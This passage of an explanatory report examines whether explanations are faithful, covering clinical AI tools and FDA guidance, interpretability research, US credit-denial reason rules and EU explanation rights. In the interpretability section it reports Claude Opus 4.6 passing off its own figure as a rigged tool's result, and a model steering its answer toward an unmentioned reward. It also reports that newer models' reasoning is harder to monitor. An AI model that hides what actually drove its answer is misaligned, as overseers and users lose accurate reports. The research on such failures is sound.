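Citations may also make clinicians less critical. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* found a link between supportive citations and less resistance to wrong advice, though physicians who already agreed with the advice may have judged its citations more favorably. The link is still a reason not to count citations as a safeguard until someone has measured how often clinicians open them.

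A citation can be accurate but unfaithful if a tool retrieves a guideline and cites it correctly, but gives an answer that the model learned in training. A developer can test for this by changing a threshold in the retrieved text and checking whether the recommendation changes. If the answer doesn't depend on the guideline, replacing an outdated guideline will not update the advice.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe a failure of this kind in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In their test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user would have wrongly assumed that the answer came from the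 tool.

### Turning internal activity into text

To find out why, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the model's internal activity into words. At each point in a text, a language model's state is a long list of numbers. Their method trains two copies of the model together. One copy receives the list and writes a description of it, and the other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the list. They score the result by

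$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the original list, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ is the average list. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions carried most of the information but by no means all of it.

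In the arithmetic case, the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own figure. A separate method that traces influence inside the network gave the same result.

Other experiments tested whether the model uses what the descriptions contain. In one, the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions mentioned it. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activity from the edited text and fed the difference back into the model. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A similar edit to a plan for a rhyme worked only about half the time.

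These tools can therefore reveal the kind of influence that written reasons omitted in the hint tests. However, their descriptions contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. One description named a particular historical source when the passage was only about Korean historical records in general. Broad themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any hypothesis by another method.

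That advice suits an engineer investigating a fault, but a clinician usually needs a specific detail, such as whether the model used today's potassium result or last month's. The researchers could check only claims about the text, since nobody can observe what a model "believes" to compare with the description. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a hospital that buys a commercial service would not normally have.

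The Jacobian lens, another, simpler tool, calculates which words an intermediate state makes the model more likely to produce (Bergmann, 2026, *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*). *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports a preliminary result from a version that filters out spurious words and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

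In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work with near-term results. The team considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity, so it does not treat them as finished tools. It wants to use them to catch and investigate misbehaviour, where an expert can check a finding in other ways. A clinician with one patient and no other way to check a finding would need more reliable methods.

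Lindsey also gives a reason to expect less from written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither finding shows that the reasons these models write are false, but a model that can work out more of a problem without writing it down can leave more out of its written reasoning.

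### Language-model tools under the clinical standard

The FDA's January 2026 guidance never mentions language models or generative AI. The agency's August 2026 request for comments concerned devices, so it did not settle which language-model tools are not devices. That has to be determined from the general criteria and from examples that resemble what these tools do.

The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines, or against software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. This applies only if a professional reviews and finalises the output and the software meets the other criteria. This policy does not cover the summary tool if its recommendation uses information that nobody can verify as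 coming from "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines, textbooks and peer-reviewed studies.

This condition probably separates tools that show their sources from tools that cannot. For example, a tool might find the current guideline on preventing strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, quote the criterion for prescribing a blood thinner, and show the guideline's date beside the patient's age and history. A cardiologist can verify all of this. If "basis" means the sources and evidence, the tool can satisfy the review criterion even if the model reached its recommendation in some other way. A tool that answers from what the model learned in training has no identifiable source to show, even if its reasoning is fluent.

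The FDA also recommends describing the algorithm's data and validation results, so good citations alone do not complete the documentation. A company that builds on another firm's general-purpose model may not know what data the model was trained on. The company can still validate the finished tool on the recommendations the tool is meant to give, which is easier for a narrow tool than for one that accepts any question. Clinicians can also type urgent questions into an open text box. The FDA thinks they lack the time to review the basis for an answer in urgent cases, and checking eight references takes longer than glancing at a chart.

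If "basis" means how the model reached its recommendation, none of the four kinds of text is good enough yet. Written reasons can leave out the factor that decided the answer, citations may not have affected it, and descriptions of the model's internal activity are unreliable in their details.

Afolabi and colleagues argue that faithfulness must be central to evaluating language models in medicine. How much it matters to a clinician depends on what else the clinician can check. When a published criterion settles the question, the clinician can apply it and disregard the model's reasoning. Many decisions have no such criterion, for example whether a frail patient with three illnesses would benefit from an operation. The model can cite studies of each illness, but its recommendation comes from weighing them against each other, and the clinician can review only the model's own account of that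 weighing.

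## Credit: the reasons a lender must give

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender that refuses an application or worsens the terms of existing credit has taken "adverse action" and must give the applicant its principal reasons. The applicant is rarely an expert and usually learns the reasons from a short letter. Regulation B sets out the details in 12 CFR 1002.9. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the regulation from the Federal Reserve in July 2011 and reissued it as *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011).

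### What the letter must contain

A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, according to CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule. It can put its reasons in the same letter or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. Section 1002.9(b)(2) rules out two uninformative answers: that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards, and that they did not reach a qualifying score. The commentary adds that:

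- the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored";
- the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see its relevance (the CFPB's example is the age of a car);
- no fixed number of reasons applies, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant;
- the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" will do in place of "too short a period of residence".

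Requiring accurate reasons amounts to requiring faithful ones, which goes further than anything the FDA requires of clinical software. But a lender can meet this requirement with very few words, such as "length of residence." An applicant who reads that will probably guess that they have not lived at their address long enough. With a black-box model, that guess could be wrong, because the model may count a long stay against some applicants.

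Many lenders combine a score with a loan officer's judgement. When they refuse a loan, the reasons they give must come from the stage the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the score but an officer refuses the loan, the lender must give the officer's reasons, even if the score used the same facts. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses, the reasons must come from both stages. An attribution covers only the model's part, so the lender also needs a record of what the officer considered. Where a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

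### The separate notice about credit reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires a lender to disclose when it relied on information that came from neither the applicant nor its own files, and to name the company that supplied any consumer report that contributed to the refusal, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains. PYMNTS notes that an applicant's rights over a rental record therefore depend on how the lender obtained it. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them.

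None of this satisfies ECOA. If a bank refuses somebody because their credit report shows missed payments, the CFPB expects the letter to name the missed payments, not just the use of a report. The bank also can't substitute the key factors behind a credit score for its own reasons, because the score may be only one input to its model. An applicant may therefore receive a list of score factors and a different list of the bank's reasons, both correct. The FCRA notice is still useful because it tells the applicant which company to contact about an error.

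### One score, two principal reasons

Even a fully readable model leaves the lender some choice about its reasons. Suppose a bank uses the formula

$$\text{score}=600+10\times\text{years of credit history}-2\times\text{debt ratio in percent}$$

where the debt ratio is the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments. The cutoff is 560. An applicant with three years of history and a debt ratio of 45% scores 600 + 30 − 90 = 540, and the bank refuses. How much each factor contributed depends on whom the bank compares the applicant with:

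| Comparison | History | Debt ratio | Score | Effect of applicant's history | Effect of applicant's debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 10 years | 30% | 640 | −70 | −30 |
| Average applicant at the cutoff | 2 years | 30% | 560 | +10 | −30 |

Compared with the average applicant, this applicant lost the most points for a short credit history. But their history is slightly better than that of people who only just passed, so debt accounts for the whole refusal when that group is the comparison.

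The CFPB allows a lender to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those at or slightly above the minimum passing score. The lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. Two banks with the same formula could therefore lawfully give the same person different principal reasons. One would list "length of credit history" and then "debt in relation to income", and the other would list only "debt in relation to income".

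The difference matters to the applicant, who needs 20 more points and could get them by waiting two years or by cutting the debt ratio to 35%. A letter that puts history first steers them towards the slower remedy. But suppose the applicant has eight years of history, and the bank's figure is wrong because an old account is missing from the credit report. With the right figure, the score would be 590, well above the cutoff. The letter that mentions only debt would give the applicant no reason to look for the missing account.

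Bordt and colleagues worry that a lender can choose the explanation that suits it. That worry thus applies even to a two-line formula, although both sets of numbers are exact. A bank with only two inputs could list both, but a bank with hundreds must leave most of them out. It could limit its discretion by fixing one comparison group in advance, using it for everyone and naming it in the letter, but the commentary doesn't require any of these steps.

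### Models that do not score each factor separately

Both of the CFPB's methods assume that the lender's system scores each factor separately. A traditional scorecard does, but a neural network or a large set of boosted trees does not, so a lender that uses either has to rely on the clause about substantially similar methods.

SHAP has a good claim to qualify. For a linear score, the interventional version is the same calculation as the official method and gives exactly the numbers in the table, provided that the lender uses the same comparison groups as its baseline. When inputs interact, however, there is no separate score for each factor to compare with SHAP's results. Suppose the bank's model takes off another 40 points when an applicant has less than five years of history and a debt ratio above 40%. With the average applicant as the baseline, SHAP assigns half of that penalty to each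 factor, for a total loss of 90 points from history and 50 from debt. If recent credit inquiries lower the same applicant's score by 45 points, debt ranks above them. Without its half of the joint penalty, debt would account for only 30 points and rank below them. The commentary has no rule for dividing a joint effect, so this ranking reflects a reasonable convention rather than a fact about which factor mattered most in the model.

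Lenders also have to turn a model's inputs into reasons. A model may have six inputs about card balances that each lower an applicant's score by 10 points, and one about missed payments that lowers it by 40. Missed payments come first if the lender ranks inputs individually, but balances come first, with 60 points, if it groups them under a single reason. Grouping usually makes the letter easier to read, and it also reduces SHAP's problem with dividing attribution among correlated inputs. But a group that is too broad hides the actual reason. For example, "education" would poorly describe a factor that measures how many former students of the applicant's college defaulted on their loans.

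### Tests of explanation tools on lending models

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, examined these tools with researchers from Stanford in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). They tested products from seven technology companies, along with open-source methods, on credit models that ranged from simple to complex. They judged the reasons for refusal on fidelity (whether the named factors helped to describe how the model reached a refusal), consistency (whether different tools and models gave similar reasons) and usability (whether the information served the purposes of a notice). Some tools reliably identified relevant factors, even for complex models, but others did not, and no tool was best for every task.

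This is encouraging for lenders because it suggests that choosing the tool carefully matters at least as much as the complexity of the model. But it doesn't establish that every letter is right, since a tool can find relevant factors for most refused applicants and still rank those factors wrongly for some, who are also entitled to accurate reasons.

The order of the reasons can also change between runs of the same tool, as Hwang and colleagues found using borrowers' records. The first reason in a letter could then depend on which random sample the software drew, and a bank would struggle to defend it as the principal reason if the applicant's lawyer asked for a second run. Exact methods such as Tree SHAP avoid this problem but still depend on a comparison group.

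Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a SHAP value also does not reliably indicate which way an applicant should change an input. A notice may lawfully omit that direction, but an applicant will naturally infer one and may act on it.

### The vendors' case and the case for constrained models

Companies that sell lending software, such as Zest AI, have defended reasons based on Shapley values and related methods. They have a commercial interest, because lenders will not buy complex models if they cannot write lawful notices, but their argument is serious. Cruder techniques remove one factor at a time, which can miss a factor that matters only in combination with others. Shapley values take every combination into account, and they add up to the full difference between the applicant's score and the baseline. Lenders can apply the same rule to everyone and use a more accurate model than a scorecard.

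Better models may bring considerable benefits. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) lists more accurate prediction of default and the chance to serve customers whom lenders have traditionally overlooked, but adds that machine learning is more technically complex and needs new approaches to compliance and validation. An applicant whom a scorecard would reject but a better model would approve benefits more from getting the loan than from a clear explanation of the rejection.

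The properties that vendors cite don't show that an explanation meets ECOA's requirements. Attributions add up whichever baseline the lender picks, so the total cannot show that the first reason in the letter is the right one. A lender that needs to explain a refusal can also use a constrained model, which is an option between an old scorecard and an unrestricted black box.

A lender can use an additive model, which lets it apply either of the CFPB's methods directly because there are no joint effects to divide. Another option, which can be combined with the first, is a monotonic constraint. For example, the lender can require that the score never rise as debts rise, whatever the applicant's other circumstances. The reason "debt in relation to income" then means what the applicant will take it to mean, although the constraint does not make a complex model readable.

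Constraints reduce accuracy if the true relationship is irregular or if interactions matter a great deal. A bank can't infer from the benchmarks discussed earlier how much accuracy it would lose on its own loans, so it should measure the loss on those loans. If the loss is negligible, the argument for using a black box with a post-hoc explanation is weak. If the black box would let the bank lend safely to many more people, there is a real case for using it, and the bank should spend some of the gain on testing the reasons it gives applicants.

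### What the CFPB withdrew, and what it left in force

The CFPB applied the notice duty to complex models in two circulars but withdrew both on 12 May 2025. *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists them among nearly 70 guidance documents that the agency revoked that month. Circular 2022-03 covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. In Circular 2023-03, the agency told lenders not to rely on its sample forms and their checklists where these did not reflect the actual reason for a refusal, according to *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023) by ICBA, a community bankers' association.

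RiskTemplate's *AI Explainability Documentation* (2026), a trade page from April 2026, tells banks that Circular 2023-03 "still requires" specific and accurate reasons. The circular had already been withdrawn, but the statute and the regulation still require those reasons. Better Markets' *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026), from a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, also says that the withdrawal left the requirement in place.

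The withdrawal removed the agency's clearest statement that lenders must validate post-hoc explanations, which the commentary does not mention. Lenders could still infer this duty from the demand that reasons "accurately describe" the factors used, since they can hardly know that the reasons do so without checking. The CFPB had also begun to press the point in its examinations. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), published that January, dealt with lenders that used credit scoring models, including machine-learning ones. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025), a lawyers' commentary, called it the agency's clearest direction yet on matters including how lenders derive reasons from such models.

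Accounts of that report differ in emphasis. Better Markets writes that examiners found credit refusals that lenders could not explain as the law requires. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor writes that the CFPB wanted lenders to improve their practices, including by "rigorously testing and validating" their reasons. A lender that has not validated its reasons may still have sent accurate ones, but neither it nor the applicant can know whether it did.

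The CFPB also amended Regulation B itself in 2026, with effect from July. The amendments do not appear to change what a notice must contain, because in late August the agency's online commentary still included every requirement described above. They mainly target liability for disparate impact, which arises when a policy that looks neutral harms one racial or other protected group much more than others. Better Markets wants the change reversed, because machine-learning models can discriminate through neutral-looking inputs such as a postcode or a college.

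The change affects notices indirectly. If regulators look for discriminatory patterns less often, applicants will have to rely more on notices, which are badly suited to revealing them. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations paid $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general, who had found that its underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The model used the default rates of applicants' colleges, which penalised graduates of historically Black colleges, even some with strong credit scores. A faithful notice could have told one graduate that their college's default rate had counted against them, but not how the lender treated everyone else, which was the evidence of discrimination. PYMNTS reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that newer data, such as rent and employment records, can also serve as proxies for unfair lending.

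### Bank supervision in 2026

Bank supervisors also care about explanations, because a bank that misunderstands its models may lose money. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models. The new guidance covers how banks develop, validate and monitor models, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and the OCC states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism.

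A boosted-tree model for loan applications still falls within this guidance. Generative and agentic AI do not, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Better Markets objects that the old guidance treated novelty and complexity as signs of greater risk. This objection matters in lending because a language model that assessed applications could write fluent reasons that omitted the deciding factor. ECOA would forbid such a notice, but the guidance would not prompt anyone to test for the omission. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* likewise complains that bankers must resolve many of their concerns about AI themselves.

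The agencies promised to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. The OCC's spring risk report listed a "lack of explainability" as one of the challenges of more advanced AI, according to *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) by the law firm Goodwin.

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions, titled *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows a recent executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes its six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. When a bank classifies a system's risk, it may weigh explainability along with other factors, such as a decision's consequences and whether the bank can reverse it. The OCC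 also acknowledges that a system's opacity may make an outcome harder to explain, and that banks' legal obligations stay the same. The framework creates no new expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks need not use it to assess themselves.

Better Markets published a fact sheet criticizing the framework later that month. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group believes the framework ignores the risk that a model will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. The group also accuses the OCC of neglecting the responsibility of boards and senior managers, and of being inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category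 of risk.

The complaint about inconsistency looks justified. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk, yet Morrison Foerster also reports that boards "may establish" one. The complaint about boards is overstated, since the framework does mention them, though it describes only what they may do. On fair lending, the OCC can answer that ECOA already binds every bank, but applicants, unlike examiners, cannot test whether the stated reasons match the model. Giving examiners a procedure for this test, such as changing the named factors on a sample of refused applications and checking whether the scores recover, would protect applicants without adding any duty for banks.

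Better Markets wants lenders to show, before they deploy a system, that it can produce specific, accurate and individual reasons. It also wants to ban complexity as a defence, which would in substance restate current law. The first requirement would be new, and more valuable, because an inaccurate method may currently generate letters for years before anybody examines it.

### Can one letter be lawful, faithful and useful?

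The bank with the two-factor formula can write a letter that is lawful, faithful and useful. Naming debt and credit history satisfies the law, and both reasons are faithful because the formula uses them. To make the letter useful, the bank would have to say more than the regulation requires. It could write that its records show three years of credit history and a debt ratio of 45%, and that on the day of the decision either five years of history or a debt ratio of 35% would have been enough. The applicant could then check both figures against their own records and choose which one to improve, and would no longer depend on which comparison group the bank had used for its ranking.

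A lender using a black-box model can probably still write a lawful notice. The CFPB does not prescribe a method, and a lender that uses exact SHAP values with one of the accepted comparison groups, and has tested the resulting reasons, can reasonably argue that they are accurate. No agency has confirmed this for machine-learning models, and the argument is much weaker for a lender that simply takes the top four bars from a default chart. It is harder to promise that the reasons are faithful to the model's decision. The lender can truthfully report which factors lowered the score relative to a stated group, but "principal reason" suggests to most readers that the factor decided the refusal, and a SHAP ranking does not establish that. The lender can check by rerunning the model with that factor changed.

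The same reruns would make the letter more useful, since they show which changes would have led to approval. If the lender has built the model so that lower debt never reduces the score, and a rerun shows that a debt ratio of 35% would have led to approval, then any lower ratio would also have been enough, as long as the applicant's other details and the bank's policy stayed the same. An unconstrained model doesn't guarantee this, and no explanation method can add the guarantee afterwards.

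## The European right to an explanation and to contest a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, mainly so that they can contest them. Article 22 prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

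Only the preamble to the GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision", and preambles are not binding, so Bordt and colleagues could write in 2022 that the GDPR contained no general right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, has since settled part of that question in a dispute over a phone contract.

### A contract for ten euros a month

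In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused to sign or extend a contract costing ten euros a month with a customer known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrets protected it from saying any more. It had told CK little except that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". A federal court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied, even though it had disclosed nothing further.

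CK sued again. She had good reason to distrust the information from Dun & Bradstreet, which showed that her credit was very good even though the actual assessment had led to the refusal. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that CK needed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value, so that she could check the score herself. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

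The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let her identify which of her data the company used. The company must explain even a complicated calculation, but giving her a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The Court reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for them.

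The phrase "actually applied" means the explanation must be faithful, much as US credit law requires reasons that accurately describe the factors used. But a short summary is harder to verify than a formula. CK might have been able to recalculate her score from the expert's list, but not from a clear paragraph about her age and address. The CJEU addressed only part of this problem. It noted that another part of Article 15 lets her see her data and check that they are correct, and that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the actual result and the one it had given her. Even with correct data and a readable summary, she could not confirm that the summary matched the model.

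The CJEU's ruling on trade secrets puts authorities in a better position to compare an explanation with the formula behind it, although it does not require them to do so routinely. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

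### When a score is the decision

Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions. This could have left a gap if a lender said that its staff made the final decision and the scoring agency said that it had only supplied a number. The CJEU closed much of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer whose credit application had failed because of a SCHUFA score wanted to know the logic behind the score.

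The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it to make, carry out or end contracts. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 fall on the credit agency and not just the lender. This helps applicants, because the agency knows how the score works and the lender may not. The ruling may also matter outside credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for people to make.

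A lender that follows the score almost every time probably relies on it heavily enough for the right to apply, but one whose officers regularly depart from it may not. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many scholars doubt the value of a right that applies so narrowly, and that a similar rule in the GDPR's predecessor went largely unused.

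### Two newer duties

Two newer laws apply even when a person makes the final decision. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) applies whenever a lender's assessment of a consumer "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision, and can also express a view and request a review. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes many systems used in education, employment and public benefits. It requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

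| Law | Who must explain | To whom | Trigger | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that makes the automated decision, which can be a scoring agency | The person whose data it used, on request | A fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The consumer, on request | Any automated processing of personal data in the credit assessment | 20 November 2026, through national laws |
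| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The affected person, on request | A decision based on an Annex III system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | 2 August 2026 in the original Act, but uncertain since the 2026 amendments |

The uncertainty about Article 86 arises because the 2026 amendments postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, which suggests that it kept its original date. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so a deployer might argue that nobody can use the right until the high-risk rules take effect. (Systems for critical infrastructure are in Annex III but outside Article 86.)

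Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) concludes that Article 86 has no role in credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive has its own rule. That is probably right for ordinary consumer loans, but the directive does not cover mortgages or a sole trader's business loan, so Article 86 might still apply to those.

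Where it applies, Article 86 requires information that no attribution contains. Suppose a university uses a model to score applications and its staff read only those that score above 70. A rejected applicant needs to know this rule and that nobody read the application because it scored 61. A SHAP chart of that score shows neither the rule nor the role of the staff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the United States has no such general right.

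The laws do not specify how much detail "logic" requires. Górski shows that the term could mean anything from a statement that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. An appeal court in Amsterdam required only the weights that a system gives each factor across all cases. In the SCHUFA case, the Advocate General, who advises the CJEU before it rules, thought that people should receive both general weights and the reasons for their own result. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* fits the Advocate General's view better, since it requires an explanation of how the company used one person's data to reach "a specific result". Górski expects the GDPR to guide the interpretation of the directive because their wording is similar.

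### Counterfactual explanations

The CJEU made one concrete suggestion. The Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. In the notation of Günther and colleagues, slightly simplified, the program looks for

$$v^*=\underset{v}{\arg\min}\;\lVert v\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x_0+v)\neq c(x_0)$$

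Here $x_0$ is the applicant's data, $v$ is a change to the data, $\lVert v\rVert$ is the size of that change, and $c$ is the decision. The explanation is $x_0+v^*$, the nearest case that gets the opposite decision.

The applicant in the earlier example, with three years of credit history and a debt ratio of 45%, scored 540, which was 20 points below the cutoff of 560. The score rises by 10 points for each year of history and falls by 2 for each percentage point of debt, so a debt ratio of 35%, five years of history, or a mixture such as four years and 40% would have been enough. The applicant could be sent a different letter based on each of these three explanations, and all three letters would be accurate.

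Which case is nearest depends on how the bank measures distance, so a rule to send the nearest one still leaves the bank a choice. Suppose it adds up the changes in each input. If it records history in years, two more years count as 2 and a change of ten percentage points in the debt ratio counts as 10, so the nearest case is five years of history. If it records history in months, the same two years count as 24, and the nearest case is a debt ratio of 35%, even though the applicant and the scoring rule are the same. With more inputs, there are many more counterfactuals to choose from. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the 20-input German Credit dataset.

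A single counterfactual also does not meet the CJEU's requirements if the bank sends nothing else, because CK has to be able to understand which of her data the company used. If the bank tells her only that a lower debt ratio would have been enough, she will not know that her address or sex also counted. The bank would have to add a list of the inputs, which is short for a two-factor formula but may include hundreds of items for a modern credit model.

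A program with no information about what people can change may give impossible advice, such as telling an applicant to be younger. Programmers can exclude inputs that nobody can change, but the remaining inputs may depend on each other. If our applicant pays off and closes an old loan, the debt ratio might fall to 35% while the recorded history shrinks from three years to two. The new score would be 550, and the bank would refuse again. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* describes proposals to recommend actions rather than new input values, using a model of how one input affects another. The bank would then need to know those effects, which are harder to establish than a credit score.

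If the bank raises its cutoff to 570 while the applicant is paying off debt, a ratio of 35% will no longer be enough. Replacing the model can also invalidate the advice. In an experiment by Bordt and colleagues, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression on the same credit data. Two different kinds of model probably disagree more than two versions of one model would, so the result may overstate the effect of a routine update. None of the three European provisions requires a lender to honour its counterfactual later. A promise to apply the same rule for, say, six months would make the advice much more useful.

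### Do explanations let people contest a decision?

Bordt and colleagues doubt that post-hoc explanations can satisfy the right to an explanation in adversarial settings such as lending, because the bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and even the model. In one test, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes patients, but SHAP gave different explanations for the same prediction. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single measurement, while a random forest with similarly low error had none. A bank could therefore pick a model that leaves applicants with no simple counterfactual and defend its choice on accuracy alone. These simulations show how much freedom a provider has, but they do not measure how often lenders abuse it.

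Bordt and colleagues argue that supervision makes the explanations redundant, because an examiner can check an explanation only by running the model, and an examiner who can run the model can test it directly for discrimination. This is a good argument about regulators, but it applies less well to applicants, who usually cannot run the model and may have no other evidence about it. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this in settings where the parties' interests conflict.

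Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming bad faith. Suppose a black-box model refuses an applicant with a debt ratio of 45% but would have accepted one with a ratio of 44.9%. The applicant objects that such similar people deserve the same decision. Even if they do, this shows only that the bank would be wrong about one of them, and the mistake might be accepting the other person. Most models make errors somewhere near a given applicant's data, so finding one is weak evidence that a particular refusal was wrong. The applicant's intuition may also be wrong, since a lender is right to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old. Freiesleben and colleagues prove comparable results about explanations from LIME and anchors.

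Of the evidence they prefer (conflicting predictions from equally good models, errors in the data, and further facts about the person), they quantify the first. If a bank could equally well have chosen any of a group of models, and its data on the applicant are correct, then

$$\Pr(\text{a randomly chosen model is wrong})\;\ge\;\min\{\Pr(\text{approve}),\,\Pr(\text{refuse})\}$$

Suppose seven of ten such models refuse the applicant and three approve. Whichever decision is right, at least 30% of the models are wrong. That figure is the minimum error rate across the models, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. The bank's model is one of the seven that refused, so its refusal is wrong only if all seven are. The split is a strong reason for somebody to review the case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision without a review.

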